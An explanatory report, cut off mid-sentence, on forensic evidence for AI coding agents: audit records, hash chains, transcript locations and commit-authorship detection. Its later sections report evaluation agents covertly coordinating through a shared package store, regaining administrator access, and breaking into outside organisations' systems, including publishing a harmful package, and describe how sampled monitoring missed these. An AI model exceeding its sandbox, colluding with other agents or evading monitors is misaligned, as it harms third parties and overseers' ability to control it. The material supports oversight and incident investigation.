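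Kernel logs convert naturally into graphs of this type. *Minos* (2026), a system for investigating attacks, uses processes and files as nodes and their interactions as edges, then works backwards from a suspicious event. PROV lacks vocabulary for work with language models. *LLMography* (2026) notes that PROV does not specify how to represent prompts, corrections or rejected suggestions.

Some links between sessions need very little data. *Soei* (2026), a prototype for analysing agent transcripts, links two sessions when the later one reads a file that the earlier one was the last to write. This would connect Tuesday's session to Monday's through a shared source file. It would miss a connection through a file that a script had changed if the transcript didn't show the change.

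OpenTelemetry, an open standard for following a request through many programs, records each operation as a span. A span has a name, a start time, an end time, an ID and usually the ID of a parent span. Spans with the same trace ID form one trace. For an agent, a trace might cover one user request, with a span for each model call and each tool call.

The span for Monday's shell command would end when the shell exited, a moment after it began. The server would keep running without a span unless someone had programmed it to report one. Wong and Chen point out that spans contain only what an application reports about itself, so they are not independent evidence of an effect. According to *Tracing the Messy Middle* (2026), the standard's spans for AI do not identify sessions across tools by default. Someone who uses both Claude Code and Cursor on a project would need extra software to follow the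 work from one to the other.

A harness could close part of this gap with little work by putting the trace ID in the environment of every command. A detached server would normally inherit the ID, as it inherits `CLAUDE_JOB_DIR`, but a cron job would not, because cron starts jobs with its own environment.

### What no benchmark tests

*From Agent Traces to Trust*, the June 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues, sorts recorded links by origin. The harness or runtime records an instrumented link as the event happens. A person or model adds an inferred link afterwards. A declared link is the agent's own statement and is the weakest of the three, because a model can cite a passage it never used or act on a memory it never mentioned.

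Causal links are nearly always inferred. For example, a log can establish that Monday's session started a server, but it can't show whether a web page would still have been stale without that server. Finding out requires a test, such as stopping the server and loading the page again.

Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works and catalogued benchmarks in 25 entries. No entry tests the whole chain from evidence and tool outputs, through memory updates and the final answer, to changes in outside systems and recovery from mistakes. Some benchmarks check the final state of a database, while others check whether a system can find the step where a run went wrong. Coverage was weakest for the links between these stages and for recovery. Wang and colleagues argue that more tasks of the current kind would not help, because benchmarks lack runs that others can replay and labels for the correct links.

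Completeness is especially hard to score because the events a trace omits can't be found in the trace itself. One proposed method is to run an agent under a reference recorder that captures everything and compare other recorders with it. Wong and Chen did this on a small scale in their trials with short-lived processes, using a separate log of each process they started.

The survey may have missed a suitable benchmark, because its search followed citations from 15 chosen works and had no independent second reviewer. But *AgentTrails* (2026), which describes a system for reconstructing dependency graphs from agent logs, also reports that the field has no benchmark with known correct answers for judging such graphs.

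### Recording transfers between stores

Most agent logs are organised around model calls and tool calls. In their November 2026 paper, Shah and Kathrotia propose a record for every transfer between the agent's stores, including compaction, memory writes, rollbacks and hand-overs to subagents. Each record has up to six groups of fields:

1. the type of transfer, the step, the session, the time and the hash of the previous record;
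2. who acted, on whose behalf and under which approval, with a count of how often that approval has been used;
3. identifiers, hashes and labels for trust and sensitivity for everything that went in;
4. the same for everything that came out, with pointers to the full text;
5. the checks that ran, their results and the user's constraints still in force;
6. for actions and rollbacks, identifiers for the saved states of the files, transcript and memory, tied to the model server's cache.

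A rollback record would also list effects that the rollback could not reverse, such as an email already sent, because later sessions need this information.

Shah and Kathrotia tested the design on 240 multi-step runs, half of them with a planted fault. The full records revealed 98.3% of the faults and identified the step responsible in the same percentage of cases. OpenTelemetry-style spans revealed 23.3%, with false alarms on 35.0% of harmless runs, and a log of tool calls alone revealed 16.7%. Without the fields that trace content from input to output, the share of causes identified fell from 98.3% to 48.3%. The researchers planted the kinds of faults their records were designed to expose, so the comparison shows that the fields help with those faults but not how much they would help in everyday work.

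The overhead was small. The median time per record ranged from 12.5 microseconds for loading context to 81.6 microseconds for compaction, and the average record was 524 bytes. These figures exclude checks that need a model, such as whether a summary has kept a user's constraint. The harness writes the records, so on their own they would not list the forty files that `migrate.sh` changed.

Shah and Kathrotia also want the harness to record which written rules have a control that enforces them. They cite Yan's (2026) finding, in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, that 84 to 96% of the security rules extracted from 481 public `CLAUDE.md` files had no matching control. A language model identified 870 passages as security rules and judged whether one of Claude Code's built-in controls could fully enforce each one, and two security practitioners checked a sample. For example, "Do not run `rails credentials`"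 has a match because a permission setting can block that command, but "Never commit secrets or tokens" has none because no built-in control reads a commit for secrets.

The range depends on how closely a control had to match the rule. It counts rules for which Claude Code offers no ready-made control, though some developers may have written their own checks for these. Yan's method also found only about two thirds of the eligible rules. An auditor can treat a log showing that a session loaded a rule as evidence that the model received it, but not as evidence that anything enforced it.

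### What a hash chain proves

A hash chain makes later changes to a log detectable. Each record r_i gets a hash that also depends on the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_(i−1), r_i)

H is a standard function such as SHA-256, and h_0 is a fixed starting value. Suppose Monday's log has three records, one each for the changed setting, the server and the closing message. If someone later edits the first record to hide the changed setting, recomputing the chain gives different values for h_1, h_2 and h_3. An auditor who noted h_3 on Monday evening can compare it with the recomputed value and detect the edit.

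The auditor needs a separate copy of h_3 because a person who controls the log could otherwise edit the first record and recompute all three hashes, or delete the last record and leave a shorter chain that still looks valid. Bindschaedler and colleagues solve this by grouping events into batches and publishing a 32-byte value for each batch on a public blockchain. Their system added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, and publishing cost $2.30 per 100,000 events. In their tests, it detected every edit, deletion, reordering and conflicting copy, as expected from the mathematics. For audits inside one organisation, they consider a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite sufficient.

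A valid chain does not prove that the records were true or complete when the software wrote them. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that completeness is not a goal, and that an attacker who has taken over the machine can add false entries from then on.

*When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) describes an incomplete record with a correct hash. Coding agents had to record which files an approval covered, with a hash over the set. In one task, the project contained 42 files for Terraform, a tool that creates cloud resources from written descriptions. Two of Claude Code's records covered five other files and none of the 42, yet both were well formed and had correct hashes. Such errors were uncommon, as 59 of the experiment's 62 records covered every file they should have, but checking the hashes would not have exposed them.

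One remedy is to have software outside the agent write the record. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026), a research assistant, adds a line to a log for every tool call, with the time, the model and a hash of each file the call read or wrote. The log therefore doesn't rely on the agent to report each file, though it can still omit effects that the software did not detect.

### Volume, secrets and privacy

Transcripts are generally small enough to store and search, although size is the first practical objection to keeping such records. *Soei* analysed 45 of one developer's sessions from April to October 2026, which contained 102,233 records but took up only 72.6 megabytes. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that a run with a thousand transfers produces half a megabyte of audit records. A million such runs a day would produce half a terabyte daily, which a large company can store.

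System-level records and screenshots produce a lot of data. In Wong and Chen's longest test, the recorder wrote about 12 megabytes in under seven seconds. Filtering helps, and AgentSpy, for example, omits calls on files already open, but every filter discards something a later investigator might want. Search is easier to improve. Bindschaedler and colleagues compared queries on named fields with plain text search for two kinds of question. All the field query results were relevant, compared with 1.3% and 7.7% of the text search results.

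Secrets are a more serious problem. Commands and tool results can contain passwords, and a recorder that copies an agent's messages before they are encrypted also copies any confidential code or keys in them, so the log can become the most valuable file on the machine to steal. The usual response is to keep hashes and basic facts in the main log and encrypt the full text separately. In Agent Flight Recorder, each event has its own key, so an operator can show an auditor three events out of a thousand without exposing the rest. That protection fails if a court or an attacker obtains the master key used to derive the others.

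Anyone who sees a hashed password can try to guess it by hashing a list of likely passwords and comparing the results, so Shah and Kathrotia recommend keyed hashes, which can't be checked this way without the key. When software removes a secret altogether, the record should say so. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends that records distinguish evidence withheld under a policy from evidence that nobody captured, since an auditor would otherwise see the same blank in both cases.

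If the agent shares an account with a person, a recorder also logs what the person does, which is a privacy concern even when every password is removed from the log. Running the agent under its own user account solves much of this. AgentSpy restricts its audit rules to the agent's account. Separate accounts would also let anyone reading an ordinary process list tell the agent's programs from the developer's.

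Wang and colleagues note that privacy and auditing can still conflict, because deleting private material can remove what an auditor would need to verify. Keeping the text outside the chain eases this conflict. If the chain covers only a hash of each text, an operator can delete the text and the chain still verifies. An auditor could then confirm that Monday's session ran a command at 15:12, but might no longer be able to find out what the command was.

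## What forensic examiners can recover afterwards

Audit rules and process recorders help only if someone turned them on before the agent ran. A forensic examiner usually arrives after the session has ended and people have continued using the machine, and has to work with whatever is left.

### Collecting evidence before it changes

*Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (Brezinski and Killalea, 2002) tells administrators to collect the most short-lived evidence first. The order starts with the processor's registers and cache, followed by memory, the process table and network state. Temporary file systems come next, then the disk, then logs held on other machines. The guidelines also advise against shutting the machine down until collection is complete.

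For Monday's preview server, an examiner would first save the process list, the server's environment and its open ports, because all of these vanish when the server stops. The examiner would then save the log in `/tmp/preview`, and finally the disk. Tuesday's agent reasonably stopped the server to repair the page, but doing so destroyed the evidence that would have shown most quickly where the server came from.

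The examiner then makes an image of the disk, a bit-by-bit copy that includes space no current file uses, where parts of deleted files may survive. A hash of the image makes later changes to it detectable. The examiner analyzes a second copy, because opening files can change their access times. Brezinski and Killalea also warn against trusting the programs on the suspect machine. An agent is a poor tool for this examination because its session writes its own transcript and may create files in the directories being examined.

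Once the copies are safe, the examiner merges the times of file changes, log entries and transcript records into one timeline. Brezinski and Killalea recommend noting how far the machine's clock differs from UTC and which time zone each timestamp uses. Many logs use UTC, while file listings usually show local time. In July, an examiner in Berlin who overlooked this would place events two hours off and could attribute changes to the wrong session.

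Examiners can use a timeline to recover facts that no log contains. The transcript shows when `migrate.sh` ran, and the disk would show forty configuration files last modified within the same second or two. This works only for files that have not changed since, because a file normally keeps only its latest modification time.

*Digital Investigation Techniques*, a review by Lyle, Guttman and colleagues (2022) for the US standards institute NIST, finds the science behind such methods sound but describes several limits. A recovered file may be incomplete or contain pieces of an unrelated one, and two examiners may find different parts of the evidence. Deliberate changes can be hard to detect. The meaning of an artifact can also differ between versions of the program that made it, which is a particular problem with agents because their software changes quickly.

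### A disk image after every action

An examiner also has to know where an agent's software keeps its records. Gruber and Hilgert worked this out for OpenClaw in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*. They installed a February 2026 version in a virtual machine running Debian Linux and carried out one action at a time, such as setting up the agent, sending it a voice message, adding a calendar event or starting a subagent. Their procedure had five steps:

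1. Read OpenClaw's source code to find where it might store data.
2. Save an image of the disk, perform one action and save another image.
3. Compare the two images with software that lists every file created, deleted, renamed or modified, and every changed timestamp.
4. Filter out changes that the operating system makes by itself.
5. Open the remaining files and compare their contents with what the experimenters had typed.

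An action σ_i changes the disk from state q_i to state q_(i+1), and the difference δ_i between the disk images of those two states contains the action's traces.

The method needs an image from before the action, which an examiner in a real case rarely has unless a backup exists. But the resulting catalogue is useful on any machine with a similar version. Nearly everything lies in a hidden folder called `.openclaw` in the user's home directory:

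| Location | Contents |
|---|---|
| `agents/<id>/sessions/*.jsonl` | Transcripts with messages, tool calls, results and any reasoning the model's provider released |
| `agents/<id>/sessions/sessions.json` | An index of sessions, with models, channels and token use |
| `openclaw.json` and its backups | Current and earlier settings and permissions |
| `workspace/*.md` and `workspace/memory/` | Standing instructions, a profile of the user, and notes |
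| `cron/jobs.json` and `cron/runs/` | Scheduled jobs and a history of their runs |
| `subagents/runs.json` | A temporary list of subagents and their tasks |
| `media/inbound/` | Files the user sent |
| `/tmp/openclaw/*.log`, outside the folder | Runtime logs |

The transcripts are the richest source. Each record has its own ID and its parent's ID, so an examiner can often trace a user's request through the model's reasoning to a command and its result. When someone deletes a session, OpenClaw keeps the transcript but adds `.deleted` and the time to its name. It also removes the session from the index, so an examiner who relied on the index would miss the transcript.

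Transcripts can mislead a reader in two ways. A subagent's transcript labels the parent agent's instructions as coming from the user, so someone who reads only that file might blame a human for an order the parent agent gave. A transcript also contains more than the user saw, so it is poor evidence of what the user knew, even though it is good evidence of what the agent did. With Google's Gemini models, for instance, OpenClaw passed on only the text marked as final, while the file on disk also kept the reasoning and the tool results.

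### Five classes of evidence

Gruber and Hilgert sort the traces into five classes, which they call planes:

- Reasoning and cognition: the model's recorded reasoning, which has no equivalent in ordinary software.
- Identity and configuration: the model, instructions, tools and permissions that determined what the agent could do.
- Knowledge and recall: notes, user profiles and search indexes that built up as the agent ran.
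- Communication: who exchanged messages with the agent, through which channels, and what each could see.
- Actions and effects: tool calls, scheduled jobs, subagents and their recorded results.

They tested the scheme against published lists of artifacts from Microsoft's AutoGen, a framework for teams of agents, and from ChatGPT's mobile app. Every AI-specific artifact fitted one of the five classes, but this is a weak test because the classes are so broad that most records would fit at least one. The scheme is more useful as a checklist. The earlier examination of AutoGen had recovered neither reasoning nor structured records of actions, partly because AutoGen had stopped logging them. An examiner using the checklist would at least notice that these two classes were empty.

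OpenClaw saves whatever reasoning the model's provider sends, which for most leading models is a summary, sometimes with an encrypted version of the full text. Gruber and Hilgert found the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash informative, but they also cite experiments in which models did not mention in their reasoning cues that had shaped their answers. An examiner can use the reasoning to find actions worth checking, but it does not prove why the agent took them.

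### What the disk loses, and what it never held

OpenClaw deletes runtime logs older than 24 hours only when its logging software starts or the logging settings change. Older logs may therefore survive if OpenClaw has run for several days without a restart, but an examiner who restarts it to look at its history may erase some of them. By default, OpenClaw also removes each entry from its list of subagents 60 minutes after creating the entry. The subagent's transcript often remains, and the parent agent's transcript contains the session ID that links the two.

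If a subagent does something odd on Friday afternoon and an examiner arrives on Monday, its entry in the subagent list will be gone. Friday's runtime log will probably be gone too if anyone has restarted the program. The transcripts, the settings and their backups, and the history of scheduled jobs should still be there.

OpenClaw never stores the complete context it sends to the model. It assembles the context for each call from instructions, notes, earlier messages and tool descriptions, and keeps only those parts. An examiner can rebuild some of it because the transcript records what the agent read or wrote with its file tools. But if the user edited a notes file in an ordinary editor, no tool call would record the change, and the rebuilt version would be wrong from then on. The list of tools available to the model is also hard to recover. Some runtime logs include it without a session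 ID, so the examiner has to match it to a session by time.

An agent can handle the same request differently each time, so repeating a request, a normal check for conventional software, proves little. When Gruber and Hilgert asked for a reminder, OpenClaw sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited `HEARTBEAT.md`, the checklist the agent works through at intervals. An examiner who looked only at the scheduled jobs would sometimes have missed the reminder. Gruber and Hilgert attribute the variation to randomness in the model, small differences in the assembled context, and outside services that return different answers at different times. Settings files, stored credentials and folder layout stayed the same from run to run, so examiners can rely on file locations more than on file contents.

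The experiments covered one operating system and a selection of ordinary actions. Gruber and Hilgert did not examine memory or network traffic, or test how long the traces survive in normal use. They also left out the traces that Linux itself keeps, which examiners already know well. Those traces are often the only direct evidence that a server ran or a setting outside `.openclaw` changed.

### A tool call missing from the transcript

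OpenClaw records a tool call under the same ID in both the transcript and the runtime log. If the log contains calls 16, 17 and 18 and the transcript contains only 16 and 18, someone may have removed call 17. Gruber and Hilgert wrote `artifact-examiner`, a program that automates this comparison and merges the logs, transcripts and settings changes into a timeline. A careless deletion may also show in the transcript, because the next record still lists the missing one as its parent.

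A mismatch can also have an innocent explanation. A crash could have interrupted the writing of the transcript, or the examiner could have overlooked a file that OpenClaw renamed when a user deleted the session. Gruber and Hilgert therefore treat a mismatch as a sign of possible tampering, not proof of it.

Agreement between the two records is weaker evidence than it looks. Examiners can compare them only while the runtime log exists, which may be a single day. Both files also normally belong to the same user account, so anyone who can edit the transcript can usually edit or delete the log too. A copy of either record on another machine, or a hash chain with its latest value stored elsewhere, would make such a change much harder to hide.

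### Where other coding agents keep their records

The security company Intrinsec has published short guides to three other agents. *AI Agents X Digital Forensics 01* covers the open-source agent OpenCode, *AI Agents X Digital Forensics 02* covers Codex, and *AI Agents X Digital Forensics 03* covers Claude Code. *Blacklight* (Kramer, 2026) adds locations for Cursor and the command-line version of Antigravity. All the paths below start from the user's home directory.

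| Agent | List of prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | `.claude/history.jsonl` | Text files under `.claude/projects/` |
| Codex | `.codex/history.jsonl` | Text files under `.codex/sessions/`, sorted by date |
| OpenCode | None separate in Intrinsec's guide | A database, `.local/share/opencode/opencode.db` |
| Cursor | `.cursor/prompt_history.json` | Databases under `.cursor/chats/` |
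| Antigravity | `.gemini/antigravity-cli/history.jsonl` | Databases under `.gemini/antigravity-cli/conversations/` |

The prompt list can omit most of what an agent did. *Lab Notes*, a practitioner's blog post from April 2026, describes one simple request to Claude Code that led to 97 commands. The prompt list would hold the request, while the full transcript holds each command with its output, time and working directory. *Lab Notes* warns that only ordinary file permissions protect the transcripts from editing.

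Examiners can check the two files against each other. Each entry in Claude Code's prompt list has a session ID, so an entry with no matching transcript shows that a session existed. The transcript may be missing only because Claude Code deletes transcripts after thirty days by default.

Small errors in reading these records can change the conclusion. *Lab Notes* reports that Claude Code stores its transcripts in a `sessions` folder inside each project's folder, while Intrinsec reports that they are directly in the project's folder. The location may have changed between versions, so an examiner should search the whole folder tree. Kramer's analysis program at first counted the agent's messages together with those a person had typed, which inflated the total for Claude Code. Anyone who copies the `.codex` or `.claude` folder may also copy working login tokens, so the copy needs as much protection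 as the original machine.

These publications list locations and fields. None reports a test like Gruber and Hilgert's, in which experimenters performed known actions and then checked what remained on the disk, so less is known about the gaps in these agents' records.

### Process ancestry as evidence

Adoption hides a leftover program's original parent, so some security software records each program's full ancestry while the processes are still running. A detection rule from the security company Elastic collects the IDs of known agent processes and looks for them in the recorded ancestry of every program that triggers an alert.

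On 23 July 2026, Elastic described what this can reveal on a developer's Mac. Shells running under Claude Code opened a tunnel, a connection that makes a program on the laptop reachable from the internet. They logged in through a public tunnel address and fetched figures such as spending from what looked like a local dashboard. They also installed LaunchAgents, which are macOS login jobs, to keep the service and its tunnels running. One was a watchdog set to run every 60 seconds.

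The shells and temporary files disappeared with the session, but the LaunchAgents could survive a restart. An examiner who checked the live process list later might see only launchd as the tunnel's parent. Elastic saw this with a second tunnel program, which first appeared under a shell and later under launchd. Without the earlier records, an examiner would have had little reason to connect that program with a coding agent.

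Process ancestry shows which program started the work, but not who wanted it. Elastic says the same events could mean that a developer used an agent to reach a dashboard remotely or that something more serious was going on, and it does not choose between these explanations. Some of the sessions ran with options that reduce approval requests, so there were probably few approvals that might have helped. The transcript, if it survived, could have contained the original request. Elastic's account relies on data from its monitoring software.

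Other details show how easily an examiner could read too much into such data. Elastic's software had not captured the exact command that opened one of the tunnels, so the article reconstructs a typical one. Alerts about tunnel and VPN programs had begun on 20 July, three days before the session. A command that read a login token from the Mac's password store looked alarming but was documented behaviour of Claude Code. A generic utility had also touched Claude's memory file, which Elastic thinks may have been the agent updating its own notes through a shell.

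Elastic found the same pattern of process ancestry in shorter cases on other machines. It blocked an attempt to dump stored passwords and traced it to a Cursor session, and it traced the download of an unsigned program to Claude Code. These are cases selected by a vendor, so they show that the method works, but not how common such events are.

### What git keeps, and for how long

Before AI agents, "software forensics" often meant working out who wrote a piece of code. The usual starting point is the commit, which records an author, a committer, a timestamp for each, and a message. Git takes the names from its settings, so an agent that uses the developer's settings produces commits in the developer's name. Claude Code's optional credit, `Co-Authored-By: Claude`, is a trailer (a line at the end of the message). Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Agent or Human?* that users can also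 turn off Cursor's trailer, and that the default for crediting Copilot in Microsoft's Visual Studio Code editor changed in three consecutive releases. A sudden drop in trailers could therefore come from a software update rather than a change in how people work.

Git does not record which program edited a file, which session it belonged to, or what the user had asked for. It also does not keep intermediate versions of a file between one `git add` or commit and the next. If an agent writes a function and the developer corrects two lines before committing, Git stores the result as a single change.

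A local repository does keep more than its visible history. The reflog is a local list of the commits that each branch pointed to earlier. When someone amends a commit to remove a trailer, git creates a new commit and leaves the old one, trailer included, in storage. Running `git add` stores a file's contents even if nobody ever commits them. Git's documentation gives the default ages at which clean-up may discard such material:

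| Material | Default age |
|---|---|
| Reflog entries for commits still in the branch's history | 90 days |
| Reflog entries for commits no longer in it, for example after an amendment | 30 days |
| Stored objects that nothing refers to any longer | Two weeks |
| Records of extra worktrees that no longer exist | Three months |

Git doesn't delete anything at these ages until a clean-up runs. Automatic clean-up starts only when the repository has roughly 6,700 loose objects or more than 50 packs, which are files that bundle objects together. A small project can therefore keep abandoned commits for much longer, although a user can delete them at once by changing the settings. An examiner needs the original machine to recover these commits, because a copy downloaded from a server does not include the developer's reflog.

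The transcript may contain the best link between a commit and a session. `git commit` normally prints the new commit's shortened hash, and the harness stores that output. Searching the transcripts for that shortened hash can identify the session even when the commit has no trailer. Amending the commit or combining it with others produces a new hash, but the reflog on the original machine may still connect the new hash to the old one.

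### Labels for agent-written changes

When no transcript exists, researchers have to infer authorship from the code and its description. Most recent studies start from AIDev, a dataset of pull requests, which are proposals to merge changes into a project. *AIDev* (2026) reports 932,791 pull requests by coding agents in 116,211 repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub. A smaller, more detailed subset contains 33,596 pull requests from five agents. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), 21,799 of these came from Codex and only 459 from Claude Code.

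AIDev relies on signs that agents leave openly, such as a dedicated account, a branch name beginning with `codex/` or a line crediting Claude. *Will It Survive?* (2026) points out that these signs do not prove the agent wrote the code, because a developer can add commits to an agent's pull request. It checked a sample and found the labels less reliable for assistants that a developer supervises. The labels can also miss agents, since about 5% of the 6,618 pull requests that AIDev labels as human contain explicit signs of one.

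In *AgenTag*, Ghaleb (2026) tested whether style alone could identify an agent. He had already trained models to distinguish the five agents in *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026). For *AgenTag*, he removed trailers, links to the tools and the agents' names, then measured success with F1, which combines precision (the share of a model's answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases it finds). A perfect model scores 1.

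The overall score was 0.96, but it mostly reflected Codex pull requests, which were numerous and easy to recognise. The average across agents was 0.84, and the score for Claude Code was only 0.56. On a more balanced sample, titles, descriptions and commit messages together gave a score of 0.89, compared with 0.59 for the code changes alone. Earlier studies of human programmers had instead found coding style to be the stronger clue.

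Some of the habits are easy to see. After Ghaleb removed obvious markers, the median commit message was 35 characters long for Codex and 231 for Claude Code. Copilot opened 97% of its pull requests with a commit called "Initial plan". Ghaleb also found that a trailer left in the text can be mistaken for a writing habit. Before he removed trailers, 84% of Devin's commit messages ran over several lines, and afterwards 28% did.

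AgenTag scored 0.89 at separating agents from people on a sample with equal numbers of each. Real projects do not contain equal numbers, so it may be less usable in practice. The human examples also came from more popular repositories than the agent examples, so part of the difference it detected could be between the projects rather than between agents and people.

### How often a detector is wrong

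Horikawa and colleagues tested detection under more realistic conditions. They collected 7,837,946 commits from 1,226 established repositories and looked for work by Claude Code, Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Google's Jules. They left out Codex because they could not identify its commits with their rules. After masking the signatures, they trained detectors on some repositories and tested them on others. In the test repositories, 5.9% of the commits carried an agent's label.

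The main measure was AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen agent commit higher than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The best detector on the full test set, which weighed the words in the commit message and code, reached 0.859. At the threshold chosen for flagging commits, it found 49.7% of the agent commits, but only 33.2% of the commits it flagged came from agents.

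The low precision comes largely from how rare agent commits were:

precision = (recall × share) / (recall × share + false-alarm rate × (1 − share))

Among 10,000 commits, 590 would come from agents and the detector would flag about 293 of them. It would also flag about 590 of the 9,410 human commits, a false-alarm rate of 6.3%. If half of all commits came from agents and both error rates stayed the same, precision would rise to about 89%. A detector can therefore score well on a balanced sample but be wrong about most of the commits it flags in practice.

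Most of the signal came from the length of the message. The typical Claude Code message had 73 words, compared with 10 for people working in the same repositories. The word-based detector did much worse when it could not use that difference or had never seen the agent before:

| Test of the word-based detector | AUC |
|---|---|
| All agents, message and code | 0.859 |
| All agents, code alone | 0.716 |
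| Claude Code, against human commits of similar size | 0.600 |
| Claude Code, when absent from the training data | 0.524 |

A detector based on measured features, such as message length and the number of changed lines, worked better on an unfamiliar agent, scoring 0.702 for Claude Code. But with a threshold chosen on the other agents, it flagged only 0.5% of Claude Code's commits. OpenAI's gpt-6-sol, a more capable language model, scored 0.802 on a smaller sample when given 16 examples, about the same as the simpler detectors.

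Accuracy also changed over time. A feature-based detector trained on commits from June 2025 scored 0.83 for Copilot in July 2025, 0.61 in May 2026 and 0.78 in August 2026, without retraining. Horikawa and colleagues suggest that the score dipped and recovered because the "Initial plan" lines Copilot inserted automatically became rarer and then more common again. Human messages have also been growing longer, which makes the two groups harder to tell apart.

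The labels make these figures uncertain. A commit counts as human if it has no recognised sign of an agent, so some of the apparent false alarms may be agent commits that lack one. Horikawa and colleagues cannot tell which way this biases their results, and they advise treating signature-based counts as a lower bound on agents' activity.

They also describe a dispute that shows how little evidence an examiner may have. The maintainer of an open-source media player closed a pull request as probably AI-generated. It changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines, and none of its commits carried an agent's signature. The contributor said AI had only helped with autocompletion, while more than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment. A detector's score could have justified a closer look, but the reflog and any transcripts on the contributor's machine would have been better evidence of how the code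 was written.

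## What AI companies found when they searched old transcripts

AI companies keep millions of transcripts of their own tests, so their investigators often have records that someone examining a private laptop lacks. In July 2026, agents running in OpenAI's tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic then searched their archives for the causes of that incident and for others like it. Their reviews give the dates when the agents acted and when those actions were discovered, so readers can calculate how long the effects of a finished run went unnoticed.

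Most of the transcripts came from evaluation runs, in which an agent attempts a test task. The agent is supposed to work in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the internet and other agents.

### Notes in a package store

OpenAI's sandboxes could install software from an internal package store, which ran a product called Artifactory. Many agents shared the same login to this store. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes how the agents turned the store into a message board.

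On 8 May, an agent in a training run was working on a spreadsheet task that needed online files it could not reach. It tried to get to the internet through the store and failed, but the attempt left a file there. Four days later, another agent needed a protein database file that was missing. It reasoned that some other agent might have the file, so it left a note in the store asking for it. Other agents soon found notes like this and began leaving their own.

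| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the 8 May file |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first note for other agents | 4 |
| 13 May | Other agents begin finding notes | 5 |
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using the board and reaching the internet | 18 |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to the board, and the evaluation continues | 50 |
| 4 July | The store stops working under the agents' activity | 57 |
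| 19 July | A new alert points to the same evaluation | 72 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the Hugging Face intrusion | 73 |

These figures may understate the delay. OpenAI's table of events lists an earlier file, which agents wrote to the store on 20 April, 91 days before the company recognised the wider incident.

Other agents found the notes within a day. After the outage, responders found an unauthorised user account, unauthorised repositories and changed settings, and they rebuilt the store. OpenAI reports that the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know about the message board or see why it mattered. By then, agents had been finding notes there for more than seven weeks.

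The agents had more reason than staff to look in the store, because it was one of the few services they could reach and some had tasks with no legitimate solution. The evaluation behind the July incident, ExploitGym, tests whether an agent can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. It has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved in OpenAI's tests. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Staff mostly investigated after an alert or an outage. The shared login probably made their work harder, since they could not tell one run from another in the store's user records.

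OpenAI later found similar behaviour in other training runs. Agents first wrote notes into shared systems, often as memory or to test how a system worked. Other agents found these leftover notes and sometimes inferred that they were not alone and could use the system to collaborate, so the notes could change what later agents did.

OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, and by the next day agents had set up a new board in the rebuilt store. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside review by the AI evaluation group METR, reports that more than 50 agents found the board within a few hours. On 19 July, agents based on a different model found key material that earlier runs had left in the store and used it to regain administrator access.

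### Two companies with half the evidence each

The agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI, whose own runs had caused the intrusion, contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected any OpenAI data.

The alert on 19 July concerned OpenAI's internal systems, and at first nothing connected it with Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an account with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Its investigators had also found the address of OpenAI's package store and the same outside account.

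That comparison established the cause nine days after the first command. Until then, Hugging Face had evidence of an intrusion but nothing tying it to a particular evaluation run, and OpenAI had not connected its runs to the intrusion.

In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down everything running on the family of research models involved, but on 29 July OpenAI found and shut down one more version of the model.

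### Months of waiting and a day of searching

OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, which prompted Anthropic to check its own evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The review began on 23 July, and by the next day Anthropic had found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

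In each case, Claude was supposed to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

The earliest incidents happened in April, 84 to 113 days before anyone started looking for them. Finding them took one day, so most of the delay came before anyone had a reason to search. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything.

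In one incident, Claude published a harmful software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's automatic defences removed it after about an hour, by which time it had run on 15 systems. Anthropic didn't recognise that one of its evaluations had produced the package until it read the transcripts.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains why nobody had read the transcripts earlier. The company was already monitoring its internal coding agents but had a gap in its monitoring of evaluations. It watched some high-risk evaluations in real time and generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

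Sampling works well for common faults but badly for rare ones. If a review covers a random fraction f of all runs, the chance that it includes at least one of k affected runs is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^k

Two of the three incidents occurred in only one run each. If the review sampled 5% of runs, a figure chosen here for illustration, it would have a 5% chance of including an incident that occurred in one run and about a 19% chance of including one that occurred in four.

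### The batch that the first search missed

A search can also fail if it leaves out relevant transcripts. Anthropic used an AI agent for its July search, which missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. According to Anthropic's September assessment of the incidents, staff noticed the omission in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR.

The missing set contained a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into the systems of outside organisations in January. Anthropic found it between 182 and 242 days later, depending on the exact dates, and could do so only because it had kept the transcript. Claude Code's default setting, which deletes users' transcripts after thirty days, would have erased it long before then.

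Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, training environments and subagent logs. It worked in two stages:

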